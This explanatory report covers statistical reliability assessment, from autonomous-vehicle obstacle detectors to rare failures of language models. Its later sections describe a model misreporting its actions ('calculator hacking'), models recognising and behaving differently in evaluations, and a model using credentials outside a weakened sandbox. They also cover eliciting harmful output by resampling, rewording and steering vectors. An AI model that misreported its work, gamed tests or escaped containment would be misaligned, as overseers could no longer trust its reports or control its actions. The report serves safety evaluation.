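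The ratio bound suits a move that makes familiar conditions more common, and it requires a limit on the increase for every condition. If the new roads contain anything the old ones lacked, S is infinite and the ratio gives no useful bound. The total variation bound still works in that case, but it supports a pfd of 0.0001 only if nearly all demands stay the same. An assessor can combine the two by applying the ratio to familiar demands and assuming that the detector fails on all the others. If horse-drawn carriages, absent from the old roads, appear in 2 of every 100,000 images in the new town, and everything else becomes at most twice as common, the new pfd is at most 0.00002 for the carriages plus twice the old pfd of 0.00002, or 0.00006.

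Engineers can't measure either distance image by image, because two collections of photographs almost never share an image. Instead, they sort the images into classes such as "rain at night" and compare how common each class is in the two collections. This works only if the mix of images within each class stays the same. Rainy night images from an unlit country road and from a street of lit shop windows belong to the same class, but the detector may fail on them at very different rates.

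### Reusing tests from the old profile

The ratio bound needs a pfd for the old profile, and a test provides only a confidence bound. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what a failure-free test supports when the profile changes. Their setting is the protection system of a nuclear reactor, where each class of demand is a type of plant incident. If the testers ran nᵢ demands of class i without a failure, and class i will make up a share pᵢ of future demands, the bound at confidence 1 − α is

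$$\max_i \left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right) \times \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The reasoning resembles that behind the rule of three. A test with no failures is plausible at the chosen confidence level only if the expected number of failures during the test, summed over all classes, is at most ln(1/α), which is 3.0 for 95% confidence. In the worst case, all of those expected failures fall in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of future use.

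Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate this with 3,000 tests over five classes, the rarest of which received only six.

| Failure-free tests | Profile in use | 95% bound on the pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000, in proportion to the profile | as tested | 0.0010 |
| The same | rarest class rises from 0.2% to 10.2% | 0.051 (exact calculation: 0.040) |
| 300 more on the rarest class | any one class rises by 10 points | 0.0023 |
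| 300 more on every class | any one class rises by 10 points | 0.0010 |

The 300 extra tests on the rarest class take a tenth of the original testing effort and undo most of the increase in the bound. Extra tests on the rare class also help with the obstacle detector. Suppose it has passed 30,000 demands, of which 300 were hard. If the share of hard demands rises to 10%, the bound rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. Another 2,700 hard demands without a failure bring it back to 0.0001, so the company needs to label 2,700 new images instead of 30,000.

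An assessor may know almost nothing about the future profile except that no class will exceed some share. If the detector's roads have 20 kinds of conditions and none will make up more than 10% of demands, about 3,000 clean tests on each are enough. The total of 60,000 is only twice the number needed when the profile is known exactly. The extra testing seems worthwhile for a vehicle that will serve many towns, provided the list of 20 is complete.

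The formula assumes that no test has failed. For when some have, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes re-weighting the results by multiplying the failure rate in each class by that class's expected share of demands and adding up the products. One failure in 99,000 easy demands and one in 1,000 hard ones give an estimate of 0.00011 for a region where 10% of demands are hard. But most of that estimate comes from the single failure on a hard demand, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for hard demands alone is 0.0047. If there are no failures at all, re-weighting gives an estimate of zero for every profile, and the paper's confidence interval also has zero width because its width depends on the observed failure rate.

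### A separate estimate for each situation

Companies can also collect the evidence class by class from the start. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, into situations. Engineers choose a few features, such as rain, wind and time of day, and each combination of their values is one situation. The method assumes that the chance of failure is roughly constant within each situation.

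The method counts successes and failures separately for each situation, and this data can come from shadow operation. The estimated chance of success is (successes + 1)/(demands + 2), so a situation without data starts at 50%. The estimate's uncertainty is 2/(demands + 2), which starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Both formulas come from subjective logic, a way of calculating with degrees of belief. To get one figure for the whole domain, the method weights each estimate by how often its situation occurs, and that frequency is also an uncertain estimate.

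Sometimes the vehicle cannot determine which situation it is in. If it assigns rain a probability of 0.8 and the detector then fails, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. This simple split ignores the evidence that the failure itself provides about the situation. Suppose the vehicle assigns a 90% probability to a demand being easy and 10% to it being hard, and hard demands fail a hundred times as often. Given a failure, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the demand was hard at 92%, yet the method adds 90% of the failure to the easy count. Over time the method underestimates the failure rate in the hard situation, which is dangerous if hard demands later become more common.

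Herd and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated detector with eight situations and a known failure rate in each. After 5,000 cycles, every estimate had moved close to the true rate, but the rare situations still had wide uncertainty ranges. The true situation was always known in the simulation, so it did not test how the method splits failures between situations.

They then used real images. They trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 annotated driving images, and ran it on the 10,000 validation images. They recorded whether the detector found each labelled person.

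| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of finding a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The detector performs much worse in fog at dawn than the overall figure suggests. Herd and colleagues list this situation among those that need more testing because the evidence is thin. But even with only 22 people, the 95% interval from the same uniform prior is about 10% to 44%, well below 65%. The main reason for caution is that several of the 22 may have been in the same picture, in which case they are not 22 independent demands.

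For the whole domain, the method gave the same 65% as the pooled count, but with 21 times the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues argue that the pooled figure can be overconfident, which is true if conditions change. If future driving had the same mix of situations as the validation images, and the demands were independent, the ordinary binomial calculation would already allow for the mixture. The separate estimates are useful when the mix changes. For a place where a tenth of people appear in fog at dawn and the rest on clear days, the estimates give an expected detection rate of 61%.

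These results are much worse than the figures in a safety case. The detector that missed 35% of labelled people had a failure rate 3,500 times the obstacle detector's limit, although many of the people it missed may have been distant or mostly hidden.

### Thinly covered situations

The validation images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The estimated chance that the detector finds such a truck is 33%, mostly because the assessor started from an assumed value of 50%. The starting value matters when there is so little data. Changing it from 10% to 90% raised the estimate for people in fog at dawn from 22% to 28%, but moved the clear-day estimate by less than 0.05 percentage points.

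Wrong weather labels do more harm. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into other situations and found that the estimates for situations with few results changed visibly even when they moved only a few. By their counts, if 1% of the clear-day people were labelled "foggy, dawn", the estimate for that situation would rise from 25% to 51%. By their own formula, its uncertainty would also fall, from 0.083 to 0.030, because the misplaced results count as evidence. They nevertheless conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false confidence.

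Finer divisions make thin coverage worse. Ten features with three values each give 59,049 situations, and most will contain no data. Broad situations can hide clusters of failures by averaging them with other results. Herd and colleagues mention failures that cluster around people in dark clothes at night, which a situation called "night" would hide. They also warn that the method never gives old results less weight and does not account for conditions that nobody listed.

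A situation with few tests does not always need more. One that makes up 1 in 100,000 demands adds at most 0.00001 to the pfd, even if the detector always fails in it. But the assessor must combine the bounds for different situations properly. If 30,000 failure-free demands are spread equally over eight situations, each situation has 3,750 demands and a bound of 0.0008. Averaging the eight bounds gives 0.0008 overall, eight times the bound from pooling all the demands. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives 0.0001 from the same record, because it allows for any one situation having a pfd as high as its own bound, but not all eight at once.

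### What survives retraining

Moving a vehicle to new conditions changes how often its detector receives images it gets wrong, while retraining the detector changes which images those are. Training adjusts weights that the network uses for every image, so an update meant to improve the detection of cyclists in low sun can also alter the output for a pedestrian at noon. In their study of road testing, Zhao, Salako and colleagues count the thorough retraining of a component as a change that could noticeably affect a vehicle's safety.

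The old network's successes are therefore not a sample of the new network's behaviour. Much of the other evidence still applies: the labelled test images, the estimate of the operational profile, the checks on the labels and any estimate of irreducible error. The testers can run the new network on the old test images with almost no effort, as long as nobody has used those images for training or tuning.

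Recorded drives are useful too, even without labels. If the new network is wrong on an image that the old one got right, the two must disagree on that image, so only disagreements need labels. Suppose engineers replay a million independent images from the fleet and the networks disagree on 60. People label those 60 and find that the new network is wrong on 20 and the old one on 40. The best estimate is that the pfd has fallen by 0.00002. With 95% confidence, the new pfd exceeds the old by no more than 0.00003, even if the 40 corrections are ignored. This takes 60 labels and measures the effect of retraining instead of assuming it. But the method relies on a good bound for the old network and on replayed images that match future use.

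### Arguments that the new version is no worse

Miles driven by the old version cannot be replayed so easily, since the vehicle's own actions shaped what happened. Assessors have therefore looked for ways to carry such a record across an update. IEC 61508 counts experience only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, find it reasonable to object that this is too strict, because a small change seldom ruins a system. But it is hard to judge how much weight the old evidence should still carry.

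In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) start from the assessor's confidence c that the new system's pfd is no higher than the old one's, then apply conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the old pfd is at most 0.001, and c is 90%. Before any test of the new system, the worst-case probability that it fails on its next demand is 0.11, because nothing limits the pfd if the belief is wrong. This probability drops to 0.005 after 10 successes and 0.00104 after 1,000, but it never goes below 0.001. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs some confidence that the old system was perfect, which is hard to justify for an image classifier.

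Littlewood and colleagues prove that using beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's pfd has a fully specified distribution with a mean of 0.001. After 100,000 successes by the new system, this prior gives a chance of failure on the next demand of about 0.000009, whereas the worst case is 0.000026. The prior can be too optimistic because an improvement can turn a system bad enough to fail testing into one just good enough to pass.

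Zhao, Salako and colleagues derived the worst-case confidence in a bound b for the new system. The assessor has confidence a that the old pfd is at most e, and confidence c that the new system is no worse. If the old pfd could be zero, and a and c add up to more than 1, the result after clean records of n_old and n_new demands is

$$\frac{(a+c-1)(1-e)^{n_{old}+n_{new}}}{(a+c-1)(1-e)^{n_{old}+n_{new}} + (1-a)(1-b)^{n_{old}+n_{new}} + (1-c)(1-b)^{n_{new}}}$$

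The numerator covers the case where both versions are good. The second term in the denominator covers the case where both are slightly worse than the limit, and the last term covers the case where the old version was perfect and the update made it slightly worse than the limit. The table applies the formula to the obstacle detector with a = 0.9, e = 0.00001 and b = 0.0001, and shows how many clean demands the new version needs for 95% confidence.

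| Old version's clean demands | c = 80% | c = 95% | c = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 | 21,900 | 9,100 | 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 22,400 | 5,600 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 29,900 | 12,300 | 0 |
| 300,000 | 52,100 | 34,600 | 16,200 |

If c were 100%, the two records could be added together, and the new version would need no tests in any row. A doubt of 5% removes most of this benefit. In the first row, the new version needs 9,100 demands, more than the 8,300 that the old one needed, because the assessor's 90% belief concerned only the old version. Very long old records make this worse, because they are evidence that the old version was perfect, and a perfect system is the one an update is most likely to harm. Zhao, Salako and colleagues found the same pattern for vehicles. After 69 million miles without a death, a new version needs another 19 million miles if c is 99%, and 170 million if c is 80%.

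Salako and colleagues discuss three possible grounds for such confidence. The strongest is an added safety monitor that can only trigger a safe action. The new system can then fail only on demands where the old system also failed, so the pfd cannot rise unless the monitor itself does harm. A stress test is also a good case. If the test contains more of the demand types on which the system fails most often, and the mix within each type matches real use, the pfd in use should be lower than in the test. Fixing a known fault is weaker evidence because some fixes introduce new faults, and the assessor should base c on how often similar fixes have done so.

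Retraining differs from the first case because the new network's failures need not be a subset of the old one's. It also casts doubt on another assumption that Salako and colleagues examine, that an improvement is equally likely however good the old version was. Suppose a team trains ten networks from different random starting points and puts the best into service. An eleventh network from the same process has only a 1 in 11 chance of beating it. The better the old network was by luck, the less likely its successor is to match it.

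Later papers cover operation soon after a change, when the new version has little record of its own. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) again assumes that the change is an improvement. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) also assumes prior confidence that the system has no faults. This second assumption fails for a retrained image classifier, whether or not retraining improved it.

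### Monitors that limit the claim

A company can restrict its claim to the conditions it has tested and add a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the vehicle drives. Some monitors check the conditions with a rain sensor or a map of approved roads. Others look for unfamiliar inputs by comparing each image, or the network's internal response to it, with those from training. When the monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle slows, stops or hands over to another system.

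Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the hard demands in the rainy region, where 10% of demands are hard. The remaining pfd is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001, or about 0.000014, far below the 0.00011 without a monitor. But this calculation holds only if the detector does no worse on the hard demands the monitor misses than on those it catches. The detector fails on only 1 in 1,000 hard demands, and the monitor misses 50 in 1,000, so every failure could be among those 50, in which case the monitor would prevent none of them. For example, glare that hides a pedestrian from the detector might well make the scene look ordinary to a monitor that uses the same camera.

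For unfamiliar inputs, the cautious course is to assume that the detector fails on every one the monitor overlooks. The bound is then

$$\text{pfd} \le \text{pfd in tested conditions} + \text{share of unfamiliar demands} \times \text{monitor's miss rate}$$

Suppose the pfd in tested conditions is at most 0.00005 and 1% of demands are unfamiliar. A monitor that misses 2% of the unfamiliar demands adds 0.0002, which brings the total to as much as 0.00025 and exceeds the limit. The miss rate has to be 0.5% or lower. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 600 unfamiliar demands without a miss, far fewer than 30,000. But a fair sample is hard to find, because nobody has collected the unfamiliar inputs that matter. A monitor that flags snow and cartoon drawings as unfamiliar may still accept a new kind of vehicle.

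False alarms are also a problem. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary images raises about 360 false alarms an hour. The fallback can also fail. If alarms occur on 2% of demands and the fallback fails once in 1,000 alarms, that adds 0.00002 to the bound.

Engineers can count a monitor's misses in the same way as a classifier's. The miss rate in the bound is the share of demands needing an alarm that the monitor missed. Salako and Muhammad give a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. If only 20 of those decisions needed an alarm, the monitor missed one in ten. To judge such cases fairly, engineers must determine the right answer independently of the monitor's output. Salako and Muhammad cite a test by Farid and colleagues of a monitor that checks predictions of how other road users will move. The test compared those predictions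 with what the road users then did.

A measured miss rate also applies only to the version of the network it was measured on. Zhao, Salako and colleagues note that changing the learned part of a vehicle changes which failures its safety subsystem has to handle. Suppose the old detector fails on 100 demands in a million and the monitor catches 95 of those failures. Retraining cuts the failures to 20, but the monitor catches only 10 of them. The detector now fails one-fifth as often, but the vehicle's uncaught failures have risen from five to ten in a million demands.

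## Estimating rare failures of language models

A language model usually picks each token of its answer at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. The obstacle detector gave each image the same label every time, and its pfd was the total probability of the images it got wrong. For a language model, each prompt x also has a chance p(x) that a sampled answer to it is a failure, and the sum becomes

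$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{x} Op(x)\,p(x)$$

The binomial bound still holds for language models if the test prompts are i.i.d. draws from the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that the concepts of software reliability carry over to language models but are much harder to apply. In the paper's example, a company will accept a customer-support assistant for billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. A test of 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough. It is harder to decide what to count and to support claims about much rarer failures.

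### What is missing

Many requests have no single correct answer, so each output needs a judge. In large tests this is usually another language model, and Zhao notes that such judges tend to favour longer answers and their own outputs. Rare failures are hard to count even with a good judge. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a test of ten million queries produces about 1,000 false alarms. People can check the flagged answers, but this will not reveal the harmful answers that the judge passed.

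The operational profile also differs between users and changes over time. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who sends nine questions of the easier kind for each harder one would see a failure rate of about 13%, and a user with the opposite mix about 41%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The rate of the typical kind varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it, although updates to the models' instructions explain some of that variation.

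Someone who wants a harmful answer from a language model can ask again or reword the question, whereas pedestrians don't look for the detector's blind spots. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. A failure rate measured on ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

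It is unclear what counts as one demand on a language model. It could be a reply, a conversation or a whole task. An agent that edits files and runs programs may take hundreds of steps on one task. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1 step in 10,000 and each task has 300 steps. About 3% of tasks contain a bad step if the bad steps are spread out, but only 0.01% do if every step in an affected task is bad. A safety case that gives only the rate per step therefore leaves the rate per task uncertain by a factor of 300.

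### Once in ten million

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in ten million. A test of 100,000 random queries has a 1% chance of containing such an answer. If people send the model 300 million queries a day, it will give about 30 dangerous answers daily.

A test of 100,000 queries with no failures supports an upper bound of 0.00003 on the failure rate. At 300 million queries a day, that bound would allow up to 9,000 dangerous answers a day. Supporting a bound of one in ten million takes 30 million queries without a failure, and a person or an automated grader has to judge every answer.

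### Making the rare failure common

Importance sampling reduces the number of prompts needed by drawing them from a different distribution, in which failures are common. It corrects for the change by weighting each result by the prompt's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million. The testers put the phrase in half of 1,000 test prompts, so each of those 500 prompts has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. If 100 of them cause a failure, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in five million.

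The method works only if the testers know roughly which inputs are likely to cause failures. If a second phrase also causes failures but the test distribution hardly ever produces it, nearly every run will miss it and underestimate the failure rate.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up a version of the problem whose answers they could check. They used three tiny models and eight artificial distributions of prompts, with each token drawn independently. The rare event was one particular token being the model's top prediction for the next token. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion random prompts and selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

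The importance sampling methods used gradients, which indicate how changing an input token would affect the target token's score, to find prompts more likely to produce the target. Activation extrapolation doesn't require finding a failing prompt. Its best version records the model's last internal activations on n random prompts and splits each into two parts, one of which points towards the target. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, to make n² artificial samples. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

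Importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation. Both beat the best constant guess, and plain sampling could do no better than that guess at these probabilities. But importance sampling often found no failing prompt and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real assessment. The true values are also imprecise for the rarest events, because an event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

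Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the score with one that stays finite at zero. They found that activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the rarest events, probably because the two parts are not really independent. Their estimator applies adaptive multilevel splitting to the model's activations, a method Dong and colleagues used on noisy images.

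The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised. Wu and Hilton's score gives a penalty of 6.7 points to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 points to one ten times too high. Activation extrapolation can do better under such a score because it tends to overestimate, but the new method did better on two of the three models when both errors were penalised about equally. An estimate that errs high is preferable for a safety case, but a tendency to overestimate does not amount to an upper bound with 95% confidence, and neither method provides one.

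Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a "steering vector" to its activations. They compute this vector from the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples. They then sample answers from the unsafe copy, judge whether each is harmful, and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 samples of the original model but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001.

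They also had another language model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. The lower figure is hard to check. The comparison with plain sampling left out every request that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. The method also needs the model's weights, which most outside evaluators of commercial models don't have.

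*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) observes that failures follow patterns, and presents a method that learns to sample the kinds of question on which a model fails. For error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, the method's standard error is about 1% of the estimate. At an error rate of 0.01%, plain sampling would need 100 million questions to reach that precision.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model produces extremely long output, using as few as 200 queries. Their method needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the results varied substantially with the distribution used to generate the prompts. They describe the probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment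 prevalence".

### Forecasting from the worst queries in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They first estimate p(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for every query in the test. Even if no answer was harmful, some queries will have come closer than others. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. They then fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such a score is, and extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which says that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel. If pₙ is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, the assumption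 amounts to

$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k}$$

where the fit determines C and k.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4 between these ranks, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds for each tenfold increase in queries. For 100,000 queries this gives 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%. If the highest probability in the test had been 10⁻⁵, the same calculation would give 0.03%, about a fiftieth as much. Fitting a line to ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

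The table gives the average errors on two sets of tasks, converted from logarithms to factors. The misuse set measured the probability of harmful text about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the other set asked models multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
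|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 50 times | 250 times |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 20 times | 320 times |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 1.15 times | 1.3 times |

Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest misuse probability were within a factor of ten. If the average error of a factor of 50 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety case.

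Most of the misuse tests saved compute by using the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. All the experiments assumed that the test queries came from the same distribution as queries in deployment, and that attackers didn't adapt. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to 300 million requires more than five.

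### Rehearsing a release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI test a new model on real conversations instead of artificial prompts. They take conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour, and the resulting rates are forecasts for the new model. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to check the forecasts.

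Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. They helped more when rates changed, beating that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A binomial bound would not have allowed for these differences. Two cases in 100,000 replies would give a 95% upper bound of 6.3 per 100,000, less than a fifth of the real rate.

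The method is plain sampling, so it cannot reliably detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing one is about 10%. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, which would be importance sampling again.

### When a model recognises the test

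All of these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and never fails on those, but otherwise behaves as it does in use. The measured failure rate is then only (1 − r) times the real one. If r is 96%, 100,000 queries without a failure give only as much evidence as 4,000 unrecognised queries, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.00003 to 0.00075. The correction could be larger if the model is best at recognising tests of the situations in which it would misbehave. If it recognises every test, no number of clean results can bound its failure rate in use.

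The 96% is not equal to r, because a model may classify an input as a likely test without changing its behaviour. The test is also still a fair sample if the model classifies inputs this way equally often in ordinary use. The bias depends on how much that rate differs between testing and ordinary use, and on how much the classification changes behaviour.

Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 recognises that it is being tested. When asked to classify records of its own earlier work, the model labelled at least 98.9% of standard tests as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. It reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of alignment test runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In simulated deployments, every measure of recognition was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use. Ordinary conversations are therefore the best test material, but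 rare-event methods need unusual prompts, which a model may recognise more easily as tests.

Less is known about how test awareness affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much those choices changed or in which direction. Without that estimate, an assessor cannot correct the failure rate measured in the audit.

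### Numbers and verbal levels

Developers now publish numbers for common misbehaviour but tend to describe the risk of rare, severe harm in words. OpenAI has started simulating deployment alongside its other checks before a release, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as "low", as Help Net Security reported in November 2026. When Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. This rate cannot be converted into a probability of failure on demand, because it comes from scenarios designed to test containment, not from the tasks that users set.

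Williams and colleagues argue for numerical forecasts because anyone with access to the real traffic can check them after release. A forecast of a "low" failure rate is much harder to prove wrong, because it could mean one failure in a million queries or one in a billion. At 300 million queries a day, the first rate gives 300 failures a day and the second gives about one every three days.

The argument for stating the risk in words is that giving a number would imply knowledge nobody has. The probability of a catastrophe that has never occurred would have to come from expert judgement or a very long extrapolation, and aviation's software guidelines don't use failure probabilities for software at all. Much of the relevant evidence also isn't a count of demands. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview considers experience with previous models,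 the monitoring of training, and capabilities such as keeping secrets.

Developers have good reason not to invent a probability of catastrophic failure, but they could publish the bound that their tests support. A million simulated conversations without such a failure would support a bound of three per million, which still allows up to 900 failures a day across 300 million conversations. A rating of "low" therefore has to depend almost entirely on other evidence.

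## Putting the number into a complete safety argument

A bound from testing covers only one part of a safety case. The builders also have to show that the bound is tight enough for the system's intended use and that the rest of the argument holds. For an obstacle detector, they start by working out where a requirement such as 0.0001 comes from.

### From harm down to the network

Dong and colleagues work through this task for their simulated underwater vehicle. They start with properties that owners and operators want, such as the vehicle keeping a safe distance from the equipment it inspects. They then do a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which a team of experts asks, for each part of the system, what would happen if it did not behave as designed. The team uses guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value" to prompt these questions.

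One entry concerns the data sent from the object detector to the path planner. A misclassification can make these data wrong, and the consequences include erratic navigation, a failed inspection and a collision. The entry lists three mitigations: acoustic guidance, keeping the maximum safe distance under uncertainty, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. The pfd requirement comes from that minimum reliability.

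Dong and colleagues next write each hazard as a chain of events. A misclassification, for example, leads through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance. The chains become paths in a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top, component failures at the bottom and logic gates in between. The event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. Engineers can calculate the probability of the top event from the component probabilities. They can also set the probability of the top event first, then try different component probabilities until they find a combination that looks achievable.

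The top probability has to come from outside the tree. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use. The UK principle is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which gives no fixed figure. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For autonomous systems, Dong and colleagues favour a comparison with human performance, which for the underwater vehicle would mean the performance of divers and remote operators. They warn that data on this may be lacking, and they set no figure.

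The data for road vehicles are better. The table shows how a target is derived for the vehicle that carries the obstacle detector. The human crash rate comes from Waymo's benchmark, and the other inputs are invented for illustration.

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes of human drivers | 0.21 per million miles, at 20 miles an hour | 4.2 per million hours |
| Target for the vehicle | a tenth of the human rate | 0.42 per million hours |
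| Share for failing to brake for an obstacle | just under half | 0.2 per million hours |
| Collisions allowed from this cause | 1 in 20 causes a serious injury | 4 per million hours |
| Failures to brake allowed | one encounter an hour needs braking | 4 per million encounters |

The vehicle still meets twenty obstacles an hour, but most of them never enter its path. A demand is now an encounter that needs braking, so evidence takes longer to collect. At one such encounter an hour, collecting 30,000 takes 30,000 hours of driving, compared with 1,500 hours for 30,000 encounters of any kind.

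### A fault tree for failing to brake

Suppose the vehicle has a laser scanner as well as the camera network, and either can raise a warning. The vehicle will fail to brake if the brakes fail, the planning software does not act on a correct warning, or the camera network and the scanner both miss the obstacle.

| Event | How it arises | Probability per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle fails to brake | any of the next three events | 0.000003 |
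| Brakes fail | component failure | 0.000001 |
| Planner ignores a correct warning | component failure | 0.000001 |
| No warning arrives | camera network and scanner both miss | 0.000001 |
| Camera network misses the obstacle | component failure | 0.001 |
| Scanner misses the obstacle | component failure | 0.001 |

The total of 3 in a million is within the target of 4 in a million. With these figures, the camera network needs a pfd of only 0.001, which about 3,000 failure-free encounters would support. But multiplying 0.001 by 0.001 assumes that the scanner is no more likely to miss an obstacle when the camera network has missed it.

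### When the same scene defeats both channels

Heavy rain at night can affect both a camera and a laser scanner. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard in this way. Each channel misses the obstacle in 10% of the hard encounters and in none of the others, so each has a pfd of 0.001, as in the tree. Even if the two channels fail independently within the hard encounters, they both miss the obstacle in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all encounters, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the figure in the tree, and the vehicle now exceeds its target by a factor of 25.

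In general, if p₁ and p₂ are the pfds of the two channels, and they fail independently within each kind of encounter,

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

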